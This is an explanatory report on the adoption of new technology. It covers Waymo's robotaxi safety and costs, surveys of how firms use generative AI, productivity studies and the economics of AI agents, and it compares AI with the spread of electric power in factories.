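Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often. Waymo's overall rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there.

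Waymo publishes its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The IIHS figure for injury crashes is similar, at 81%, but the two comparisons use very different rates for human drivers. These are the injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco:

| Comparison | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate |
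|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS | 0.31 | 1.27 | 76% lower |
| Waymo | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% lower |

Waymo's figure for human drivers is more than five times as high. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported injury crashes, which raises the human rate by about half. It also gives more weight to the busy streets where its cars do most of their driving, whereas IIHS used the whole urban area. Both adjustments are reasonable, but the second is large and depends on a model. If Waymo compared its own rate of 0.67 with the IIHS rate adjusted only for unreported crashes, its advantage over human drivers would still be large, at about 64%.

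Some other limits apply to both studies:

- They leave out freeways.
- The human average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a car can beat it without being as safe as a careful driver.
- Almost half of Waymo's cars in the crashes that IIHS counted had nobody inside, which left fewer people to injure.
- Waymo is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage, so nobody outside the other companies can calculate their crash rates.

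Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven models, which have better safety equipment than older cars.

Waymo says it still hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. According to IIHS data, human drivers in the areas studied were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, counting each vehicle separately. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The difference would be statistically significant if Waymo's cars had been in only one fatal crash, but would fall just short if they had been in two. Those miles also cover many versions of the software, so a good record doesn't prove that the latest version is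 as safe as the earlier ones.

### Costs, empty miles and remote staff

Alphabet doesn't publish separate accounts for Waymo, so outsiders can't tell whether Waymo loses money on each ride. But expanding the service is expensive. Waymo borrowed $5 billion in October 2026 and has raised $16 billion from investors, together about twice what General Motors spent on Cruise.

Based on the Californian figures, if Waymo had at least 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles, each averaged at most about 24 rides a day. The average ride was 4.25 miles, so each car covered at most about 100 miles a day with a passenger.

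Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California had no rider in the third quarter of 2026, up from 41.1% in the second. If a car costs $1 a mile to run, that increase raises the cost of each mile with a passenger from $1.70 to $1.92. Waymo may have put too many cars on the road for a quiet summer, or some of them may have been preparing to serve new areas, in which case the share of empty miles should fall again.

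The cars also still need people. When a Waymo car can't interpret a situation, it can request information from a remote worker. Waymo's cars made 161,824 of these requests in California that quarter, or about one every 206 miles, and the rate per mile was no lower than in the quarter before. If each request took two minutes, answering them all would take about 59 hours of work a day, or seven or eight full shifts. Real staffing must be higher, since workers have to be available at busy times, but it's clearly far cheaper than a driver in every car. The company also needs people to clean, charge and repair the fleet.

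The biggest difference from the promises of 2016 is that these cars work only in places their owners have prepared. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars in Waymo's safety data drove only on urban roads that Waymo had already mapped. The company has been adding such areas quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took less than a week. But Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months in summer 2026, and the cities in its safety data get hardly any snow, unlike Denver, where it opened in September.

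## Generative AI since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It spread far more quickly than Waymo's cars because anyone with a web browser could try it for free, while Waymo had to prepare each city before its cars could carry passengers there. Four years later, more Americans than ever use generative AI at work, but most companies still can't identify much profit from it.

### From peak to trough in two years

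In August 2023 Gartner put generative AI at the peak of inflated expectations. By mid-2025 it was heading into the trough of disillusionment, according to eDiscovery Today's *GenAI Is Heading Toward the Trough* (2025). Cloud computing took about five years to move between the same points on Gartner's charts.

Gartner's main evidence was that fewer than 30% of AI leaders said their chief executives were happy with the return on generative AI projects, on which companies had spent an average of $1.9 million in 2024. That figure reflects expectations as well as results. A chief executive who expected AI to cut costs by 30% would be unhappy with a 5% cut, even though it would please someone who had expected no savings.

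In October 2026, Gartner argued that companies could now build almost anything they wanted with AI, but that many couldn't account for what their systems were doing or what they cost (Gartner, 2026). Worries about generative AI had moved from what the models can do to whether the applications built on them are reliable and pay for themselves. Gartner recommended software that checks for wrong but plausible answers, which ordinary monitoring tools tend to miss. Google's flu model failed in much the same way, but it produced one national estimate a week, while a company's chatbot may give thousands of answers a day.

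Models kept getting more capable throughout Gartner's supposed slump. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch (October 2026) in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. A month later, a start-up's AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) wrote that human experts had gone through and understood the proof.

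These results don't settle Gartner's question about reliability. Software can check many proofs line by line, but a company that uses AI to answer complaints has no such test for a bad reply.

### Searches, web traffic and investment

Mora-López, Lopez-Lopez and Rivera-Hernaez (2026), in *Unveiling the Generative AI boom*, checked Gartner's placement against public data. They reasoned that disillusionment would weaken investment, start-up creation, web traffic, Google searches and media coverage, but they found strong growth overall, although media attention went up and down. *Has the AI hype peaked?*, a summary from Esade, the business school where Lopez-Lopez works, reports that venture capital for generative AI kept growing while venture funding in general slowed.

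The clearest dip was in web traffic between May and September 2023. Mora-López and colleagues suspect that traffic fell because students were on holiday. It recovered after AI companies released better models and new features, which may also have helped.

Generative AI could skip parts of Gartner's hype cycle because its suppliers offered it free to individuals before most companies had bought it. Early Bluetooth users had to buy a $200 headset to find out that the technology was disappointing. Someone who gets a poor answer from a free chatbot loses a few minutes and can try again when the next model comes out.

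But the study doesn't refute Gartner, because the two mostly measure different things. Searches and media coverage measure attention, web traffic is a rough measure of use, and venture capital reflects what investors expect. None of them shows whether a company that bought generative AI got its money back. Investment also rises on the way up to a peak, when start-ups crowd into the market, so Gartner may have called the peak too early. Mora-López and colleagues describe their work as exploratory. Its most useful part may be the list of indicators, since anyone can repeat the check in a year.

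### Counting the firms that use it

The US Census Bureau has the best official figures on AI adoption. It surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and about 20,000 reply. In September 2023, 3.7% said they had used AI in the previous two weeks to produce goods or services, and by late 2025 about 10% did (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

In November 2025 the Bureau began asking about AI in any business function, which also covers work such as marketing or bookkeeping. The measured rate jumped, mostly because the question had changed. It then rose from 17.3% in mid-November to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

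The Bureau changed the question again that month, following an executive order. It now asks businesses whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI" and notes that this used to be called artificial intelligence (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first two surveys with the new wording put use at 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name doesn't seem to have confused many respondents.

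In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the same survey that looked like evidence of a trough. It showed that AI use among companies with at least 250 employees had slipped from about 14% to 12%. Under the broader question, the rate for companies of that size rose steadily from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. The two series can't be joined, but the later rise means that the dip in Apollo's chart was either noise or very short.

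Businesses have also predicted their own AI adoption fairly well, if anything underestimating it. Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 20% to 23% of them expected to be using AI within six months, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). By 1 November, 25% were using it.

Linden and Fenn's thresholds put a technology with 25% adoption near the top of the slope of enlightenment. The Census question covers every kind of AI, including older machine learning, so the share for generative AI alone must be somewhat lower. Even so, generative AI is in much the same position as cloud computing was in 2014, when Gartner placed cloud computing in the trough while customers kept signing up.

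### Why the rates run from 25% to 90%

Other sources give much higher rates. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reported that "more than half of all businesses" were paying for AI in September 2026. However, that figure covers more than 85,000 customers of Ramp, a spending-management company, rather than all businesses. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the exact figure as 55.9% and also cites a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisations regularly used AI. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion.

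*Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) surveys workers rather than firms. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveys nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia.

| Who or what the rate describes | Period | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses that used AI in the last two weeks | October 2026 | 25.0% |
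| US workers who use generative AI for their job | second quarter of 2026 | 45.2% |
| Ramp's business customers that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| US adults aged 18 to 64 who use generative AI at all | May 2026 | 62% |
| Firms in four countries, according to their executives | published early 2026 | 69% |
| US workers whose firms use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |
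| Organisations worldwide, according to McKinsey's respondents | May and June 2026 | nearly 90% |

Much of the spread between surveys comes from how each one counts large firms. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, shows how American firms and workers are distributed by firm size. The last column of the table adds Willison's adoption rates for October 2026.

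| Employees | Share of firms | Share of workers | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 | 95% | 26.6% | about 23% |
| 50 to 99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% |

The average is about 23% if every firm counts equally, because nearly all firms are small, and about 34% if the same answers are weighted by each firm's number of staff. The first figure is right for someone who sells software to small businesses, and the second for someone who wants to know how many people work at firms that use AI.

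Weighting explains only part of the gap. When Census researchers weighted their survey by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), the rate for the winter of 2025–26 rose from 18% to 32%. The 78% in the first table is also weighted by employment and comes from the same winter, so a difference of 46 percentage points remains. Allen attributes a considerable share of the gap between the business surveys to the firms they sample.

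The rest probably comes from who answers and what they count as use. The Census survey originally asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and its respondents may still think of substantial projects rather than someone in accounts asking a chatbot about a spreadsheet. About one in ten say they don't know. The 78% comes from senior executives, who may know more about their firms but may also feel some pressure to say they use AI.

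Workers' answers suggest that the Census figure is too low as a measure of any use at all. In November 2025, 35% of workers said they had used generative AI for their job in the past week, but the Census survey put the share of workers whose employer used AI of any kind at only 32%. The worker survey covers some people whom the business survey leaves out, such as government staff, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. Some employees must be using AI without the person who fills in the business survey knowing about it or thinking it worth mentioning.

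### Wide but shallow

Most of this use is light. In November 2025, 12% of workers used generative AI every day. The executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged 1.5 hours of use a week. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of businesses that use AI use it in three or fewer functions.

Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) gives the most detailed account of AI use at work, based on nearly 14,000 American workers. The researchers showed each worker the ten most important tasks in their occupation, asked which ones they performed, and asked AI users which of those AI regularly helped with. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But the share of workers using AI for a task they perform exceeded half for fewer than 3% of tasks, and it did not exceed 70% for any task.

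In some jobs, AI use was far from the predicted rate. Medical secretaries used AI at a rate of 16.8%, compared with the 61% predicted from a common measure of which jobs AI could affect. Privacy rules probably limit their use, since they work with patients' records. Laundry and dry-cleaning workers used AI at a rate of 49%, about twice the predicted rate.

Workers who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks than newer users did, even among people doing similar work. Age, education and sex explained little of the difference. If people learn with practice, use will grow even without new users. But the difference may also exist because the keenest people started first.

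### The 95% headline

In August 2025, newspapers around the world reported that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were failing. The figure came from *The GenAI Divide*, a report by Project NANDA, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The report was based on a review of more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations, and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four industry conferences.

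The headline doesn't follow from the report's numbers. For AI systems built for a particular task, 60% of organisations had looked into one, 20% had reached a pilot, and 5% had put one into full use with a lasting effect on productivity or profit. If 20 organisations in 100 ran a pilot and five succeeded, the success rate for pilots was 25%. The other 80 included 40 that had never considered such a system, so it makes little sense to count those as failures.

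By contrast, more than 80% of organisations had explored or tried general tools such as ChatGPT, and nearly 40% had deployed them. Employees at more than 90% of the companies also used their own chatbot accounts for work. The benefits of such use are hard to find in companies' financial accounts, where the researchers mainly looked.

Critics also objected to the small, self-selected sample and the loose definition of success, which relied partly on what interviewees remembered. The researchers mostly observed projects for six months or less, and many firms would still have been connecting the software to their records during that time. NANDA also develops technical standards for AI agents, and the report recommended agents that can learn and remember as the remedy. The report is useful evidence that many early projects stalled, but the 95% figure is close to meaningless.

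### What companies report

Gartner's 2026 surveys are larger but not much more encouraging. Between January and April, Gartner questioned more than 1,300 leaders at organisations with revenue above $50 million, as Gross (2026) reports in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully*. Gartner found that only 22% of organisations had successfully spread AI across several business units or put it at the centre of how they work. Nearly three-quarters of senior business executives said they had successfully expanded fewer than a quarter of their pilots.

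Despite this, 85% of technology leaders planned to spend more on AI the following year. About 11% of organisations didn't know what they had spent on it in 2025, and two-thirds of the executives said they struggled to measure the return, which makes it hard to judge whether AI has met expectations.

Another Gartner survey found that 13% of chief information officers had seen significant or transformational value from AI so far, and that about one use in five succeeds (Gibson, 2026, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*). One in five is a tolerable rate for cheap experiments. If the results are independent, a company that tries ten uses has an 89% chance of at least one success. Since only 13% report significant value, most of the successes must be small.

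According to the headline of Moore (2026), a Gartner report found that just 3% of organizations say they have hit their productivity and savings goals. This figure compares results with targets, so it doesn't measure the size of the gains. A company that aimed to save 20% and saved 8% has missed its goal, although 8% would be an excellent result for most software.

McKinsey's respondents were more positive, and 37% said AI had made some contribution, however small, to their organisation's operating profit. In Yotzov and colleagues' survey, nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and to cut employment by 0.7%, over the next three years. Employees at such firms expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

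Businesses' answers to the Census Bureau about jobs are consistent with this. In the winter of 2025–26, 2.3% of businesses said AI had increased the number of people they employed, 2.0% said AI had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change.

### What researchers measured

Researchers who measured work directly have found larger gains, at least for some jobs. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer support agents as their company gradually gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, while the best agents worked slightly faster but the quality of their work fell slightly.

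A 15% productivity gain in one department can be hard to see in a company's overall results. If a tenth of the staff work in customer support and only they benefit, productivity across the company rises by about 1.5%. Sales can easily change by more than that between quarters, so an executive could truthfully report no visible effect.

The best experiment on office work in general is *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), by Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, most of whom worked for Microsoft. They randomly gave some of 7,137 workers at 66 firms access to Microsoft's AI assistant. Those who used it spent two hours less on email each week, but the researchers found no change in the amount or type of other work people did. A worker can write emails faster alone, but needs other people's agreement to cancel a weekly meeting or reassign a department's duties.

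The research group METR tested whether AI speeds up software developers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The trial involved 16 developers working on large projects they knew well, and METR randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

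That result is out of date as a measure of AI coding tools, which have improved a lot since early 2025. METR's follow-up with newer tools pointed towards a speed-up, but was hard to interpret because some developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI. The misjudgement still matters because many surveys rely on people's own estimates of how much time they save. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that American workers say they are saving more time than before. The trend may well be real, but the size of the saving is much less certain.

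*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to tax and payroll records of their earnings and hours. Workers who used chatbots said they saved about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week. The records showed no change in earnings or hours, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than about 2%.

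All four studies mainly concern tools from 2025 or earlier. A fair comparison with the models of late 2026 would need new trials, and METR's difficulty recruiting participants suggests that people willing to work without AI are getting harder to find.

### AI agents

A chatbot drafts a refund letter, while an AI agent looks up the order, decides whether the customer qualifies, issues the refund and sends the letter. The agent could save much more because nobody has to move the work from one step to the next, but it is also riskier because a mistake can cost money before anyone checks the work.

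Gartner reports that 17% of organisations have deployed AI agents and more than 60% expect to within two years. It also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of cost, unclear value or weak controls. Gartner first made this forecast in June 2025 and has not changed it, although agents have since become far more capable.

The two forecasts are compatible. Suppose 60 in 100 organisations start one agent project each, and 40% of those organisations cancel theirs. That leaves 36 with a working agent, more than twice as many as today. Adoption could therefore double in 2027 even if a wave of cancellations that year produced many stories about failure.

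Agents are hard to make reliable because errors accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a five-step task without a mistake about 95% of the time, but a 50-step task only about 61% of the time, so it can look excellent in a short demonstration and then fail in daily use. At 99.9% per step, it completes the 50-step task about 95% of the time. Real agents do better than these figures because they can notice and fix some of their own mistakes.

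An agent's costs can also grow faster than the length of its task. Providers charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes. If every step adds 1,000 words to an agent's record and the agent rereads the whole record each time, it reads about 1.3 million words in 50 steps and about 5 million in 100, so a task twice as long costs nearly four times as much. Providers charge less for text the model has already processed, and developers can shorten the record, but an agent stuck in a loop can still run up a large bill overnight. Gartner therefore recommends stopping an agent automatically when its session reaches a spending limit.

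Some projects fail because the product is not really an AI agent. Gartner estimated in 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers claiming to sell agents actually did. Suppliers had similarly relabelled their products as cloud computing around 2011. Other projects fail because the company's order and payment records are not good enough for software to act on.

### Revenue and borrowed money

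OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (Fortune, December 2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year before, but it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (The Next Web, November 2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue that quarter.

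Among Ramp's customers, the share paying OpenAI levelled off after late 2025, while the share paying Anthropic rose sharply in early 2026 and overtook it. Some of the growth OpenAI lost has probably gone to Anthropic, so two flat months at OpenAI don't mean demand has stopped growing.

The larger financial risk is in data centres. Gartner forecasts that AI providers will spend nearly $1 trillion on infrastructure in 2026 and another $6 trillion between 2027 and 2030 (Dhruvaraj, 2026, *More than $3.5 trillion in AI infrastructure spending at risk by 2030*). Gartner (2026) estimates that the owners would need $8.5 trillion in revenue through 2030 to cover their announced spending and financing costs and earn a 12% return. It expects them to get no more than $3.6 trillion (Hong, 2026, *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*).

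Gartner concludes that, by the end of 2030, over $3.5 trillion of what providers have spent on this infrastructure could be at risk of impairment. A company records an impairment when it no longer expects an asset to earn back the value shown in its accounts. The estimate assumes that providers keep spending at their current pace, as Gibson (2026) notes in *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment*, and they could slow down if revenue disappoints. Gartner analyst Will Sommer says in Dina (2026), *AI infrastructure spending*, that too many providers are trying to supply everything from chips to applications.

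The $8.5 trillion target is demanding if it requires a data centre that opens in 2030 to pay for itself by the end of that year. Allowing each data centre five years to recover its cost would shrink the gap, though perhaps not by much, because AI chips lose value quickly when better ones arrive. Even if Gartner's figures are right, the losses would fall on owners and lenders, while customers might get cheaper computing.

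In November 2026 the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to the risks in the global financial system (Reuters, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in an AI company that uses the money to buy the chipmaker's chips. Those sales look like outside demand, but if the AI company runs into trouble, the chipmaker loses both a customer and an investment.

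### Disappointment or delay

Gartner's case for a trough is strongest if limited to corporate returns. Most companies haven't spread AI beyond a few departments, very few have met their savings goals, and many don't know what they are getting for their money. But a trough implies that returns fell, and no comparable survey shows that they were better in 2023. Satisfaction may have fallen because chief executives had expected too much, even as the small gains from AI grew.

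Alternatively, this may be what rapid growth normally looks like. Companies have to retrain staff, reorganise work and clean up their records before they benefit from a new technology. This can cause a dip in measured productivity, which economists call the productivity J-curve. Many firms have also only just started using AI, and one that bought its first licences in late 2025 had almost nothing to report when Yotzov and colleagues asked about the previous three years. That period began when fewer than 4% of American businesses told the Census Bureau they used AI.

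Delay seems the better explanation so far, mainly because use keeps rising. Disappointed customers usually leave or stop buying more, and neither the Census figures nor the surveys of workers show that happening. Fashion could be keeping use high, since Wang found that executives gained in pay and reputation from investing in fashionable technologies, but that is a less convincing explanation for the laundry workers.

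The claim that productivity gains are delayed can excuse any result if nobody sets a deadline. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues have more or less set one by predicting a 1.4% productivity gain over three years. If the same firms still report no effect in early 2029, after several years of regular use and with much better models, the claim will be hard to defend.

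## Can earlier waves predict how fast AI will be adopted?

Economists who expect AI's benefits to arrive late usually start with electricity. Edison's light bulb dates from 1879, yet in 1900 only 3% of homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, published by Faster, Please!, takes these figures from a 1990 article by Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. David was trying to explain why computers had done so little for productivity, and pointed out that factory owners had waited just as long to benefit from electric motors.

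### Why factories took forty years

A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, builders stacked the workshops on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. Many owners who bought electric motors kept these buildings designed for steam and used one motor to turn the shaft for each group of machines, which engineers called group drive.

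The large gains came with unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor. Owners could get rid of the heavy shafts, put up lighter single-storey buildings and arrange the machines in the order materials moved through the plant. They could also change one department without stopping the others. But an owner needed a new factory to get all of this, and it rarely paid to scrap an old one that still worked, as David and Wright (1999) argue in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*.

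Electricity supplied just over 50% of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Over that decade, total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to the capital and labour used) grew by more than 5% a year, compared with less than 1% a year over about the previous three decades. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a few isolated inventions. Devine (1983) concludes in *From Shafts to Wires* that the energy savings mattered less than the extra output owners got from the same capital and labour.

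Electricity was one of several causes. Power from regional utilities became much cheaper after about 1914. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher in real terms than a decade before, so employers had more reason to use labor efficiently. Money for new factories was also easy to raise. David and Wright think the surge needed all of these things at once. If they are right, new technologies don't naturally take forty years, and the wait for AI could be much shorter or longer.

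### The productivity J-curve

Factory owners at least had a new building to show for their money. A company that retrains its staff and rewrites its procedures has nothing that its accountants would list as an asset. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, show how this distorts the statistics. Economists calculate productivity growth as whatever remains of output growth after they subtract the contributions of capital and labour:

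Productivity growth = output growth − (capital's share × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

The hours people spend retraining count as labour, but the skills and procedures they create don't count as output or as capital. Measured productivity is therefore too low while a company is building them, and measured productivity growth is too high once they start to raise output.

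Suppose a company has 100 workers who each make $100,000 worth of goods a year. It buys an AI system, and ten of the workers spend the next two years cleaning up records, rewriting procedures and training their colleagues instead of making goods. In the third year all 100 make goods again, and the new methods let each make 12% more.

| Year | Workers making goods | Workers reorganising | Measured output per worker | Output per worker if reorganising counts |
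|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | $112,000 | $112,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10%, stays there for a year, and then rises by 24%. Both changes are misleading because the ten workers were building something that cost the company $2 million in lost output. If that investment has to earn $600,000 a year to cover its cost and wear, half of the extra $1.2 million of output in year 3 is a return on it, and the true productivity gain is about 6%. The company needs 20 months of higher output to recover its $2 million.

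This kind of error can be large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official figure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017, mostly because of unrecorded investment related to software. In 2018 they found that the effect of AI was still small. They infer unrecorded investment from share prices. When a company's market value rises by more than its recorded investment, they attribute the difference to assets missing from its accounts. This method would work badly in a bubble, when investors' overconfidence would look like unrecorded investment.

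Researchers also have to follow the same companies for several years to tell which reorganisations will succeed, because in years 1 and 2 the companies whose reorganisations will fail have exactly the same figures as the rest.

### A test on American manufacturers

McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) have come closest to such a test in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*. They worked with the Census Bureau and used surveys of manufacturers covering 2017 and 2021. Both years were before ChatGPT, when industrial AI meant things like cameras that detect faulty products. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021, based on data from about 28,500 plants.

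The table shows the difference in total factor productivity associated with one standard deviation more AI use, a common benchmark for a fairly large difference between plants.

| Comparison | Difference in productivity |
|---|---|
| Different plants in 2021, allowing for size, industry, management and other technology | 1.33% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | about 2% lower |
| Plants that used more AI only because they had the expertise | about 44% lower |

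McElheran and colleagues got the 44% by comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle with plants whose managers didn't. The estimate relies on the assumption that this difference affected productivity only through AI use. It applies to borderline adopters, about 3% of the plants, and not to manufacturers in general. These borderline adopters tended to have fewer digital records than average.

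These losses were not just an accounting error. Plants that adopted AI held more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Most of the losses were in plants at least 25 years old. Many of these plants stopped using methods that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor staff, and this may explain about half of their losses. Like the owners of old steam-powered factories, their managers had to change more of their existing operations before they could benefit.

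The recovery is less certain than the dip. Firms that used AI in 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster than others. Greater AI use was associated with employment growth of 0.8% over the four years, while employment in the whole sector fell by 1.5%. But these figures leave out firms that closed. If all the firms were the same size and the disruption of adopting AI put just one in 100 out of business, the jobs lost there would cancel the gains at the other 99. McElheran and colleagues couldn't tell how long the average firm took to see a net gain.

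### "Normal technology" and three replies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the broadest case for delay in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that AI will probably transform the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. Researchers first have to improve the methods, then companies have to turn them into products, people have to start using the products, and finally organisations and laws have to change. A breakthrough in methods may do little to speed up that last step.

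Narayanan and Kapoor give two main reasons why the later steps are slow. First, developers can't learn quickly by trial and error where mistakes can do serious harm. A program can learn chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took two decades because developers couldn't let them crash while they learned. Second, much of the knowledge an organisation relies on exists only in its employees' heads, so each organisation has to work out for itself how to use AI.

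The simplest objection to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI is already spreading unusually fast. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that Instagram is useless until your friends join and that Netflix charged for a subscription. They add that ChatGPT apparently took another year to grow from 100 million users to 200 million. They distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

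The evidence from 2026 supports both sides. By the second quarter, 45% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, which is very fast adoption. But the executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey averaged only 1.5 hours of use a week, or just under 4% of a 40-hour week. Executives aren't typical workers, so this doesn't measure the trend since 2024, but it doesn't suggest that AI has taken over much of the working day. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, because someone can settle a major policy in one session with a chatbot. That is true of some decisions, but hours matter a great deal for a rise in productivity across the whole economy.

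A more serious objection to predicting from earlier waves is that AI keeps improving while companies are still adopting it. Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI hype* points out that, unlike electric motors, AI can help design better versions of itself, and that suppliers can deliver each improvement over existing networks. The AI Futures Project expects AI systems to start improving themselves within two to ten years of 2025. It thinks the boldest users, beginning with the AI companies, will set the pace, and that slow adoption by hospitals therefore matters little.

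By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies, much as this argument predicts. Yet most organisations in Gartner's 2026 survey had still not spread it successfully across several departments. Offsetting Behaviour's *Recursive technology, non-recursive adoption, and Schumpeterian displacement* (2026) reports an argument from the trading firm Citadel Securities that explains the gap: a technology can speed up its own development without speeding up its adoption. Rapid improvement can even cause delay. If the company in the J-curve example stopped after a year to start again with a better model, it would spend three years at $90,000 per worker instead of two.

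But suppliers can sometimes adopt a technology on their customers' behalf, whereas electricity companies didn't rearrange factories' machines for them. OpenAI's "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, had been available for almost a year, but fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day. Use rose dramatically once GPT-5 began switching to them automatically.

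The third reply is that AI can do some of the integration work itself. The AI Futures Project argues that a doctor can consult a chatbot as easily as a colleague, without waiting for the hospital to buy and install anything. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. AI as Normal Technology cites an American Medical Association survey in which only about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two figures probably measure different uses, since "clinical decisions" could include checking a dose.

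Language models can now write the code that connects two databases, so this reply is certainly stronger than it was in 2025. The remaining work is often getting permission. Privacy rules, for example, probably keep American medical secretaries from using AI more. Suppose a hospital needs 12 months to connect its systems and another 12 to get approval and train its staff. If AI cuts the first step to one month, the project still takes 13 months instead of 24.

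### Expert systems and the first software agents

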